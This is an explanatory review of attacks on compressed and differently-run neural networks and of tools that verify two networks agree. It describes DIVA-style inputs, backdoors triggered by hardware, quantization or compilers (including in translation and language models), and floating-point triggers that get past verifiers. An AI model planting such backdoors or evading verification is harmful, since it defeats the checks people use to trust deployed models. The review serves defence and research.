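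In a case study on face recognition, the original network identified 150 public figures with 99.4% accuracy and its 8-bit copy with 99.0%. DIVA made the copy misidentify the person in 98% of 450 photographs while the original remained correct. The copy ran on the type of processor found in phones, but it received the altered photographs as files. Hao and colleagues didn't test whether an alteration would still work if a security camera captured it from changing distances and angles.

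### Less access and more robust networks

Extracting the copy from a phone is easier than stealing the original from a company's server, so Hao and colleagues tested an attacker who has only the copy and trains a stand-in for the original. The success rate on quantized copies fell to between 71.1% and 96.2%. When the attacker had neither network's weights and needed two stand-ins, the rate fell to between 30.3% and 77.2%.

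Under a stricter test, an attack succeeds only if the copy's wrong label isn't among the original's five most probable labels. The attacker without any weights succeeded on 17.6% to 21% of the photographs, less often than PGD did with full access to the copy.

Adversarial training reduced the success rate much more. Hao and colleagues quantized an adversarially trained ResNet50 and repeated the attacks with full access. PGD succeeded on 10.5% of the images and DIVA on 12.8%, with DIVA set to put more weight on fooling the copy than on keeping the original correct. With a better balance, DIVA's rate was "10.1% higher" than PGD's. This probably means percentage points, which would make DIVA's rate about 20.6%, because a relative increase of 10.1% would put it below the earlier 12.8%.

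The copy was still vulnerable despite the lower rate, classifying only about 22% of the images correctly under either attack. Most of the remaining errors must have been ones that the original made too. Adversarial training had mainly turned disagreements into shared errors, which fits the earlier finding that attacks on adversarially trained networks transfer more often. Hao and colleagues think the training brings the two networks' decision boundaries closer together. They tested only one design this way.

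*Breaking TinyML* (2026), a study of networks on very small devices, suggests that ordinary attacks may often fool both the compressed and full-precision versions of a network, even without adversarial training. It found that adversarial examples made on stand-in networks worked about equally well on 8-bit hardware and on full-precision models. But the paper also describes its attack as less effective on full-precision models and concludes that the weakness is specific to quantized hardware. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the result is weak evidence for either view.

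*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a similar search to language models, looking for inputs to which a model responds differently at two levels of numerical precision. The tests concerned the safety training of four models from 2023, each with 7 billion weights. On average, the search succeeded in 84.0% of cases when the two versions used different 16-bit formats, and in 99.5% when one used a 16-bit format and the other used 8-bit whole numbers.

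A single piece of text that has to work on many requests seems to have a smaller effect. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) added one such text to harmful requests and compared how often a model and its 4-bit copy complied. The gap between the two rates widened from 8.2 to 13.6 percentage points, mostly because the original refused more often.

### How one set of weights can give two answers

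Compression changes a network's weights, but two copies with identical weights can also disagree when they run on different devices. The devices may add the same numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The exact sum is 100.8, so the second order is more accurate here, but the computer rounded correctly both times.

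Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are smaller. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), a short program calculates 0.01 × 0.01 10,000 times and adds up the results. The total should be exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that runs many neural networks, returned 0.99999994. The newer H100 groups the numbers differently, so it returned 0.99999905.

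A network computes thousands of such sums for every input, and different devices can add the numbers in different orders. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), a GPU may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes and then combine the partial results, while an ordinary processor adds the numbers from beginning to end. The order can also change on a single GPU. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies the batch size, the number of inputs that a device processes together, as the most common source of this noise in language models. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, so a GPU may process the same question slightly differently a minute later.

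Chips can also round differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different generations of Nvidia's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, keep different numbers of digits during a calculation. Many programs that nominally use 32-bit numbers also run on these units in a format that rounds the inputs more coarsely, unless someone turns it off.

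Such differences matter only very close to a decision boundary. If the tested network's threshold in the earlier toy case were 0.50 on one device and, because of rounding, 0.5000001 on another, the devices would disagree on about one in ten million inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Users would rarely notice, but an attacker can search for an input between the two thresholds.

### Images whose label depends on the software library

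Programs usually multiply matrices using a library of ready-made mathematical routines tuned to a type of chip. The common standard for these libraries doesn't specify the order of addition and accepts any method whose results are "close enough" to those of the textbook method. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, searched for images that the same network labels differently depending on the library.

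The researchers compared six libraries in all 15 possible pairs. Five of the libraries run on ordinary processors and one runs on Nvidia GPUs. They used one network each for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and FMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For each pair of libraries, they started from 1,024 test images, or 128 for ImageNet. The attacker knew the weights and both libraries, and the altered images had to be 8-bit.

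| Dataset | Two processor libraries | Processor library and GPU library |
|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet | 27–44% | 100% |

The GPU stands out only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Möller and colleagues attribute this to convolutions, the layers that slide small pattern detectors across an image and require many additions. The processor libraries all seem to share one routine for these layers, so their results differ only in the rest of the network, while the GPU has its own routine. The GPU makes little difference on FMNIST because that network has no convolutions. The GPU also ran in a different computer, so comparing it with the processor libraries doesn't isolate the effect of software.

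The 8-bit limit makes the search hard. Möller and colleagues found that most of the images lie in small pockets where the two libraries disagree. Between processor libraries, the pockets rarely extend further than 100 of the smallest steps a 32-bit number can take. For a pixel value between 0.5 and 1, this is about 0.000006, whereas neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart. The search therefore has to find a combination of brightness levels that lands in a pocket. Pockets between the GPU and a processor are much easier to hit because they can extend to 100,000 steps, or about 0.006, which is more than the gap between brightness levels.

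Images whose label depends on the library are unlikely to turn up by accident, even among adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini and Wagner attack, which also ends close to the decision boundary, produced such an image for 1.8% of seeds when one of the two libraries ran on the GPU, and for none when both ran on the CPU.

The search has no limit ε on the total alteration, so some of these images may not be adversarial in the strict sense. This matters less than usual because both libraries run the same network and should give the same label to any image.

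Adversarial training reduced the attack's success by 30% to 40%, but a longer search restored some of that success. Möller and colleagues explain that this training moves the decision boundary without removing the pockets along it.

Their own defence adds a tiny amount of noise to each image before the network classifies it. The noise is computed from the image and a secret key, so the same image always gets the same noise and the same label. The libraries still disagree on some images, but an attacker without the key can't tell where the noise will move an image, and so can't place it in a pocket. With noise as large as the widest pockets, the attack's success rate fell to 0% on FMNIST. On CIFAR-10, it fell to 0% for pairs that include the GPU and to 0.7% for processor libraries. The noise didn't reduce accuracy.

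### Models that someone has tampered with

In all of these attacks, the attacker alters the input, not the network. An attacker who can change the weights before the victim installs the network, for instance by uploading an altered copy to a public collection, doesn't need to alter the input. The images on which the networks then disagree are difference-inducing but not adversarial, since nobody has changed them.

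*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* shows that such an attacker can make chosen images get different labels on different GPUs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition known to the attacker, in this case the hardware. The attacker moves the decision boundary so close to a chosen image that differences in rounding between GPUs change its label. The tampered network keeps a median of 99.8% of the original's performance.

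Möller and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers on four Nvidia GPUs, including an A100 that they also ran in a virtualised configuration. For each pair of these five set-ups, they made 100 attempts, each with a randomly chosen image. With EfficientNet, the attack always worked. With ResNet-18, it always worked except between the two A100 configurations, where it never worked because both computed exactly the same results for this network.

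The paper gives a success rate above 94% for all the other pairs, but that figure is slightly too high for the third classifier, a vision transformer. The attack's success rate on that classifier averaged 94% in three of the set-ups, with a spread of 6 points between pairs, so some pairs must have been below 94%. All these results are for 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit formats, the attack worked almost every time unless the two devices computed identically.

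It is harder to make a single GPU give a wrong label while all the others give the right one. The attack still succeeded in 90% to 99% of attempts for most combinations of network and GPU, but in only 64% to 69% for the vision transformer on three of the GPUs. The attacker also can't hide many images in one network, since the success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images and then fell sharply.

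Möller and colleagues tried several defences on the tampered networks. Noise of up to 1,000 times the smallest step had little effect, but larger noise stopped most of the backdoors. Changing the batch size was unreliable, since the share of backdoors that survived ranged from nearly all to about half, a fifth or almost none, depending on the network and the pair of GPUs. The table gives the share that survived two other changes: running the network partly in 16-bit arithmetic and training it a little further on ordinary images.

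| Change to the tampered network | Vision transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly 16-bit arithmetic | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of further training | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Three steps of further training | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% |

Further training works best because it moves the decision boundary away from the chosen image. However, Möller and colleagues didn't test an attacker who expects further training and prepares the network to withstand it. Further training also produces another version of the network, which needs its own tests.

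Quantization can also activate a backdoor. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026), tampered translation models never swapped friend and enemy in tests at 16-bit precision, but after quantization they swapped up to 85% of such terms.

Attackers can similarly exploit compilers, which translate a network into efficient instructions for a particular chip. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes tampered models that behaved normally before compilation but afterwards always responded to a hidden trigger in the input. The researchers also found natural triggers in 31 of 100 real-world models, which suggests that compilation can make a network vulnerable to altered inputs even if nobody has tampered with it.

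### From the laboratory to devices in use

Hao and colleagues don't describe an attack outside the laboratory, and neither do Möller and colleagues in either of their studies. Dardini and colleagues state that their experiments show what is feasible under controlled conditions but don't measure how common or detectable such attacks are in real operations. The most successful attacks also require the attacker to know a lot about the target. DIVA works best when the attacker has the weights of both networks, and the attacks based on rounding require knowing which libraries or GPUs the victim uses.

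Installed versions of the same network sometimes behave differently even without an attacker. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites reports that language models with identical public weights perform differently depending on which company runs them. Possible causes include differences in rounding, quantization and prompt templates.

### Checking the version in use

The most direct defence is to inspect the network that customers use, in its final format and on the same type of device. Dardini and colleagues recommend this for quantized models. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack hidden in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises a language model. At full precision, the model's decisions and the adapter's weights looked much like those of a harmless version, but when the researchers compared the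 model's scores before and after quantization, they saw its decisions shift towards the ones the attacker wanted.

Such a comparison would also expose DIVA if the company had the altered image, which is difficult to obtain if it never leaves the phone. Phones often run a compressed copy because the original is too large for them, so they can't check every input against the original. The company could compare the two networks on a sample of inputs sent to its servers, but the sample may not include a rare attack.

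A sample of ordinary inputs is even less likely to reveal a backdoor tied to a few chosen images. This gives someone who installs a network from an untrusted source more reason to train it further. Further training removed most of the hardware-triggered backdoors, and it doesn't require finding the images.

When identical weights run on different devices, engineers can remove the cause of the disagreement by fixing the order of addition and using operations that every device rounds in the same way. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* identifies suitable basic instructions, which multiply two numbers and add a third with the same result on every generation of Nvidia GPU. Using these instructions instead of tensor cores is probably slower, since tensor cores are designed to make matrix multiplication fast.

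*OPEN-1B* applies an equally strict standard, requiring results from GPUs and ordinary processors to match to the last bit. Two devices that meet it can't give different labels to the same image, as the two A100 configurations showed with ResNet-18. But the standard doesn't help against DIVA, because a quantized copy has different weights from its original and would give different results even with perfect arithmetic.

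## Can it be proved that two networks never disagree?

A search that finds no disagreement doesn't prove that none exists. DeepXplore found no differences between two identical digit classifiers. It also found none between two classifiers whose training data differed by a single image, though these very probably disagreed on some input.

Trying every input is also impossible in practice. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 digit may become up to 3 brightness levels darker or lighter, a single seed has 7⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 663 digits. A proof therefore has to cover whole regions of inputs at once.

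### What a proof would state

Equivalence is a proved statement that the outputs of two networks *f* and *g* match on every input *x* in a region. It comes in three main kinds:

$$f(x)=g(x), \qquad \|f(x)-g(x)\|<\tau, \qquad \arg\max f(x)=\arg\max g(x)$$

The first kind of equivalence requires equal outputs, which is too strict for most compressed copies because rounding the weights nearly always changes the outputs a little. The second allows the outputs to differ by up to a tolerance τ. The third requires only that both networks give the same label. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) calls this Top-1 equivalence.

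Having outputs within a tolerance τ of each other and giving the same label are separate properties, and neither implies the other. As in the earlier examples, a shift of 0.02 in the probabilities can change the label near a decision boundary, while a much larger shift elsewhere can leave it the same. Closeness guarantees the same label only where the reference network's top class leads by at least 2τ, since the other network may score the top class up to τ lower and the runner-up up to τ higher. The lead is zero at a decision boundary, so no positive tolerance can guarantee the same label there.

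Whether two networks are equivalent depends on the region of inputs as well as the kind of equivalence. The networks in the earlier toy case, which switch from "stop" to "go" at 0.50 and 0.55, give the same label everywhere from 0 to 0.49 but not everywhere from 0 to 1. Equivalence doesn't mean that the outputs are correct, because two networks that make the same errors are equivalent. Proving equivalence is most useful when a compressed copy replaces a network that has passed an inspection, because whatever the inspectors established about the original within the region then holds for the copy too, up to the tolerance.

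### Tracking the difference

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. A common kind starts with the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a range for every neuron that is certain to contain its output. The ranges are never too narrow, so a proof based on them is valid. But they may be wider than necessary, which can prevent the verifier from proving something true.

The obvious way to compare two networks, computing a range for each output and subtracting, can overstate how much they disagree because it ignores that both receive the same input. Suppose one network computes 1.00*x* and the other 0.98*x*, for *x* from 0 to 10. The difference is 0.02*x*, which lies between 0 and 0.2. The separate output ranges are 0 to 10 and 0 to 9.8, and subtracting them gives a range of −9.8 to 10, which is 99 times as wide. Its endpoints would require one network to receive *x* = 0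 while the other receives *x* = 10.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, introduced a method called differential verification, which computes a range for the difference at every neuron instead of waiting until the end. Their tool compares networks with the same layout but different weights. Suppose a neuron outputs *a* in one network and *b* in the other, and the next layer multiplies these by *w* and *w'*. The new difference is

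$$wa - w'b = w'(a-b) + (w-w')a$$

The first term scales the old difference, and the second accounts for the difference between the two weights. If the next layer in the example multiplies by 3.00 and 2.95, the first term lies between 0 and 2.95 × 0.2 = 0.59, and the second between 0 and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The new difference lies between 0 and 1.09, which is the exact range. Computing each network's range separately would give a difference between −28.91 and 30. For a neuron with many inputs, the tool sums these terms over all its inputs.

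Paulsen and colleagues tested the extreme case of two identical networks. ReluDiff proved in less than a second that the networks' outputs matched to within an arbitrarily small tolerance. ReluVal, a single-network verifier that the researchers adapted to the task, timed out after several hours.

### What a ReLU adds

The example so far contains only multiplication, but most networks in this research also use ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Suppose *x* now runs from −10 to 10, and each network applies a ReLU to its result. For negative *x* both networks output 0, and for positive *x* they differ by 0.02*x*, so the true difference again lies between 0 and 0.2.

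A verifier that keeps only ranges can't derive this. Before the ReLUs, the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A pair of ReLUs can shrink a difference but can't widen it or reverse its sign, so the verifier can conclude only that the difference is between −0.2 and 0.2, even though half of that range is impossible. Later layers multiply this excess and add it to the excess from other neurons, so the final range can become too wide to prove anything.

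Each of the two ReLUs can be always on, always off or undecided over the region, which makes nine combinations. If both are always on, the difference passes through unchanged, and if both are always off, the output difference is zero. When at least one is undecided, ReluDiff usually has to approximate the difference.

If the final range is too wide, ReluDiff tests some sample inputs for a real violation of the tolerance. If it finds none, it splits the region in two and starts again on each half. Splitting the example at *x* = 0 solves it completely, because both ReLUs are off in one half and on in the other. When there are many inputs, ReluDiff uses the gradients of both networks to estimate which one most influences their difference, and splits that one. In one set of problems it checked about 66,000 subregions, while ReluVal checked more than 66 million.

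*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020), a follow-up tool, replaces the flat limits with sloping ones. In the example, it would put the difference after the ReLUs between 0.01*x* − 0.1 and 0.01*x* + 0.1. At every *x*, this band is half as wide as the flat range from −0.2 to 0.2. Because the limits still contain *x*, some of the excess can cancel out in later layers. To allow more of this cancellation, NeuroDiff also assigns new symbols to the differences at some undecided neurons, which later layers can add and subtract.

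Paulsen and Wang show the effect on a network with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The second network is a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Computed range of the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges, subtracted | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Sloping limits | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Sloping limits and extra symbols (NeuroDiff) | −1.65 to 1.18 |

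Splitting by the sign of a difference, instead of by input, can also reduce the excess. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related problem, where one network receives two slightly different inputs. In the example, this method would treat differences below and above zero as separate cases, which tightens the limits in each. The paper's tool solved more problems than versions that split on individual neurons, but it can still fail to prove true statements.

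### Problems solved and unsolved

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks, each paired with a copy whose weights they cut from 32 bits to 16. Forty-five of the networks advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft, and each has only five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Three classify handwritten digits and have 300, 1,024 and 4,096 hidden neurons. The last recognises activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors and has 500 hidden neurons.

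With 30 minutes for each statement, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842, while the better of two adapted single-network verifiers proved 413. For one set of 42 statements about collision avoidance, ReluDiff needed less than a minute in total, compared with more than six hours for ReluVal. Of the 97 statements ReluDiff did not prove, 19 were about collision avoidance. The other 78 were about the largest digit classifier, in a test with 100 seed images where every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels.

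NeuroDiff was up to about 1,000 times faster on the same networks, though a few seconds slower on some easy problems. With a stricter tolerance of 0.01 for the collision-avoidance scores, which run from −0.5 to 0.5, it proved 138 of 143 statements, while an upgraded ReluDiff proved 91. The paper's text gives the difference as 53 statements, but its table adds up to 47. On the largest digit classifier, NeuroDiff handled changes of up to 6 brightness levels per pixel, while the upgraded ReluDiff began to have difficulty at 4. When 27 randomly chosen pixels could take any brightness, NeuroDiff proved 83 of 100 statements and the upgraded ReluDiff proved none.

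Paulsen and Wang point out that the region for 6 levels has about 10¹³⁸ times the volume of the region for 4. Each pixel's range is only 1.5 times as wide, but the volume grows by that factor for each of the 784 pixels, which makes the increase sound more impressive than it is.

The digit results also don't show that the networks give the same labels. ReluDiff checked only that the two networks' scores for the target digit were within 1 of each other, on scores that typically run from −10 to 10. Two networks can pass this test and still disagree on any image where the top digit's lead is small.

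VeryDiff, the tool by Teuber and colleagues, replaces separate ranges with zonotopes, shapes that record which outputs rise and fall together. It computes one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference. The researchers tested it on pruned networks, some trained further after pruning, and compared it with NeuroDiff and α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. The speed-ups are medians over the problems that both tools in a comparison solved.

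| Networks and statement | Other tool | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by the other tool | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, tolerance | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Digits, tolerance | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Collision avoidance, tolerance | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43 |
| Digits, tolerance | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |
| Particle jets, label on confident inputs | α,β-CROWN | 77 | 18 | 325 |

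Teuber and colleagues warn that the 517-fold speed-up may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent most of its time on preparation in those problems. VeryDiff also found fewer violations in the digit problems (62, compared with 110 for α,β-CROWN), probably because α,β-CROWN includes adversarial attacks. An engineer who doesn't know whether two networks are equivalent therefore has reason to run a search for disagreements as well as a verifier.

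### Why matching labels are harder to prove

Tracking the difference between the two networks helped VeryDiff prove that their outputs stay within a tolerance of each other, but slowed it down when the task was to prove that their labels always match. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation applies to differential verification in general.

Suppose a verifier has proved that the lead of "3" over "8" differs by at most 1.5 between the two networks. The reference network could label an image "3" with a lead barely above 0. The other network's lead could then be almost as low as −1.5, in which case it would label the image "8". A tighter limit helps only a little, because the reference network's lead could still be smaller than any limit above zero.

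Two networks usually disagree somewhere in a large region of inputs. Pruning a network, for example, almost certainly moves its decision boundary somewhere, and the original and pruned networks label the inputs between the old boundary and the new one differently. Researchers have therefore mostly tried to prove that the labels match in small regions around individual images.

Teuber and colleagues propose a weaker statement that can hold in large regions. It requires the same label only where the reference network gives its top class a probability of at least *p*. A classifier computes its probabilities from raw scores, and a probability of *p* guarantees that the top class leads every other class by at least

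$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

in those scores. For *p* = 0.9 the lead is at least 2.2. If the lead can differ by at most 1.5 between the networks, the other network still has a lead of at least 0.7 and gives the same label.

They tested this on small networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where networks must run so fast that pruning is attractive. VeryDiff proved more than four times as many statements as α,β-CROWN, but some of the guarantees cover very little. For three networks, both tools succeeded only with *p* = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which limits the proof to inputs on which the reference network is at least 99.99999% confident. A highly confident network can also be wrong, as Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial digits showed.

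### How hard the problem is

For ReLU networks, deciding whether two networks' outputs ever differ by more than a tolerance is NP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for deciding whether the networks ever assign different labels to the same input. Running both networks is a quick way to check a claimed disagreement, but no known method always finds one, or rules it out, in a reasonable time. Proving that no disagreement exists is therefore coNP-complete. The version with a confidence threshold is at least as hard.

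The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and in the worst case a verifier may have to consider an enormous number of these patterns. Not every problem is hard, and the tools solved many in seconds, but the result means that faster computers alone are unlikely to make proofs routine for large networks.

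The largest network in the ReluDiff and NeuroDiff studies has 4,096 hidden neurons and about 4 million weights. The smallest Qwen3 language model that Khan and T compared with its quantized copies has 150 times as many weights. Progress since ReluDiff and NeuroDiff has mostly meant more and faster proofs for small networks. In 2026 Fukuda and colleagues still used the collision-avoidance networks and classifiers for digits, small photographs and traffic signs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends VeryDiff's method to comparing one network's outputs on two inputs.

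Researchers can prove other kinds of statements about much larger models. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) is about checking that programs written in different software frameworks carry out the same model's calculations. Such a check can use rules of algebra instead of following ranges through every ReLU. It can uncover a programming error, but it can't show that a quantized copy gives the same answers as the original, because the copy has different weights.

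### When the proof and the program differ

Most verifiers treat a network as a mathematical function that uses exact numbers. The program in a phone or car rounds its results, and it may add numbers in a different order on different devices. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) showed that a property proved for the function can therefore be false for the program.

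In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the result of 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ depends on the order of addition. From left to right, every step is exact and the result is 2. If the computer starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones separately, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Some verifiers widen their ranges at each step to allow for rounding. But a verifier that adds from left to right encounters no rounding here, so its range contains only 2 and excludes the 0 that a device using the other order would compute.

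Szász and colleagues hid sums of this kind in a digit classifier and used them as triggers. The tampered classifier labels 98.11% of test images correctly in its normal state, but only 0.11% when a trigger fires. Two versions react to the number format, one to 32-bit and the other to 64-bit arithmetic. Three more react to the order of addition. The researchers ran these three in eight environments, which differed in software library, processor type and batch size. They then gave the tampered networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations and checked whether each one detected the hidden behaviour.

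| Trigger | Environments in which it fired | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | the intended format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The number-format result is the most worrying in practice. A verifier running in 64-bit arithmetic can approve a network that gets nearly everything wrong in 32-bit arithmetic, which is the usual format. The hardest trigger based on the order of operations never fired in any environment, so it shows only that a failure is possible. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still catch it, because it is very hard to list all the orders a complex system might use.

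These networks had been deliberately tampered with, and the verifiers were trying to prove that a single network resists small alterations. The researchers didn't test ReluDiff, NeuroDiff or VeryDiff. ReluDiff widens its ranges to allow for rounding, but the example above shows why that isn't enough if the device adds numbers in a different order.

For an ordinary network, rounding errors are much smaller. *TAO* (2025) gives a standard limit on the error when a computer adds *n* numbers one after another:

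$$|\text{error}| \le \frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u}\sum_{i}|x_i|$$

In 32-bit arithmetic *u* is 2⁻²⁴, so adding 1,024 numbers in any order gives an error of at most about 0.006% of the sum of their absolute values. For the four-number sum above, the limit is about 6, three times the correct result, so a verifier that allowed for this error would have included 0 among the possible results. If a verifier has proved that two networks' outputs differ by much less than the tolerance, there may be room to add an allowance for rounding in both networks, although the allowance grows from layer to layer. A proof that their labels match has no such room close to a decision boundary.

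Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the device, ideally a fixed order of addition that the verifier can follow step by step. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Such numbers have the same sum in any order as long as the total fits the format, so some quantized copies may be easier to verify than their originals.

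Later work has accepted the criticism. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) also states that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many safety proofs, and describes efforts to verify the program itself, usually written in C. ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough detail about the calculation for such verification. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), which cites Szász and colleagues, also deals with networks as computers run them. Both papers are about proofs for a single network. To prove that two installed networks never disagree, a verifier would have to account for the rounding in both.
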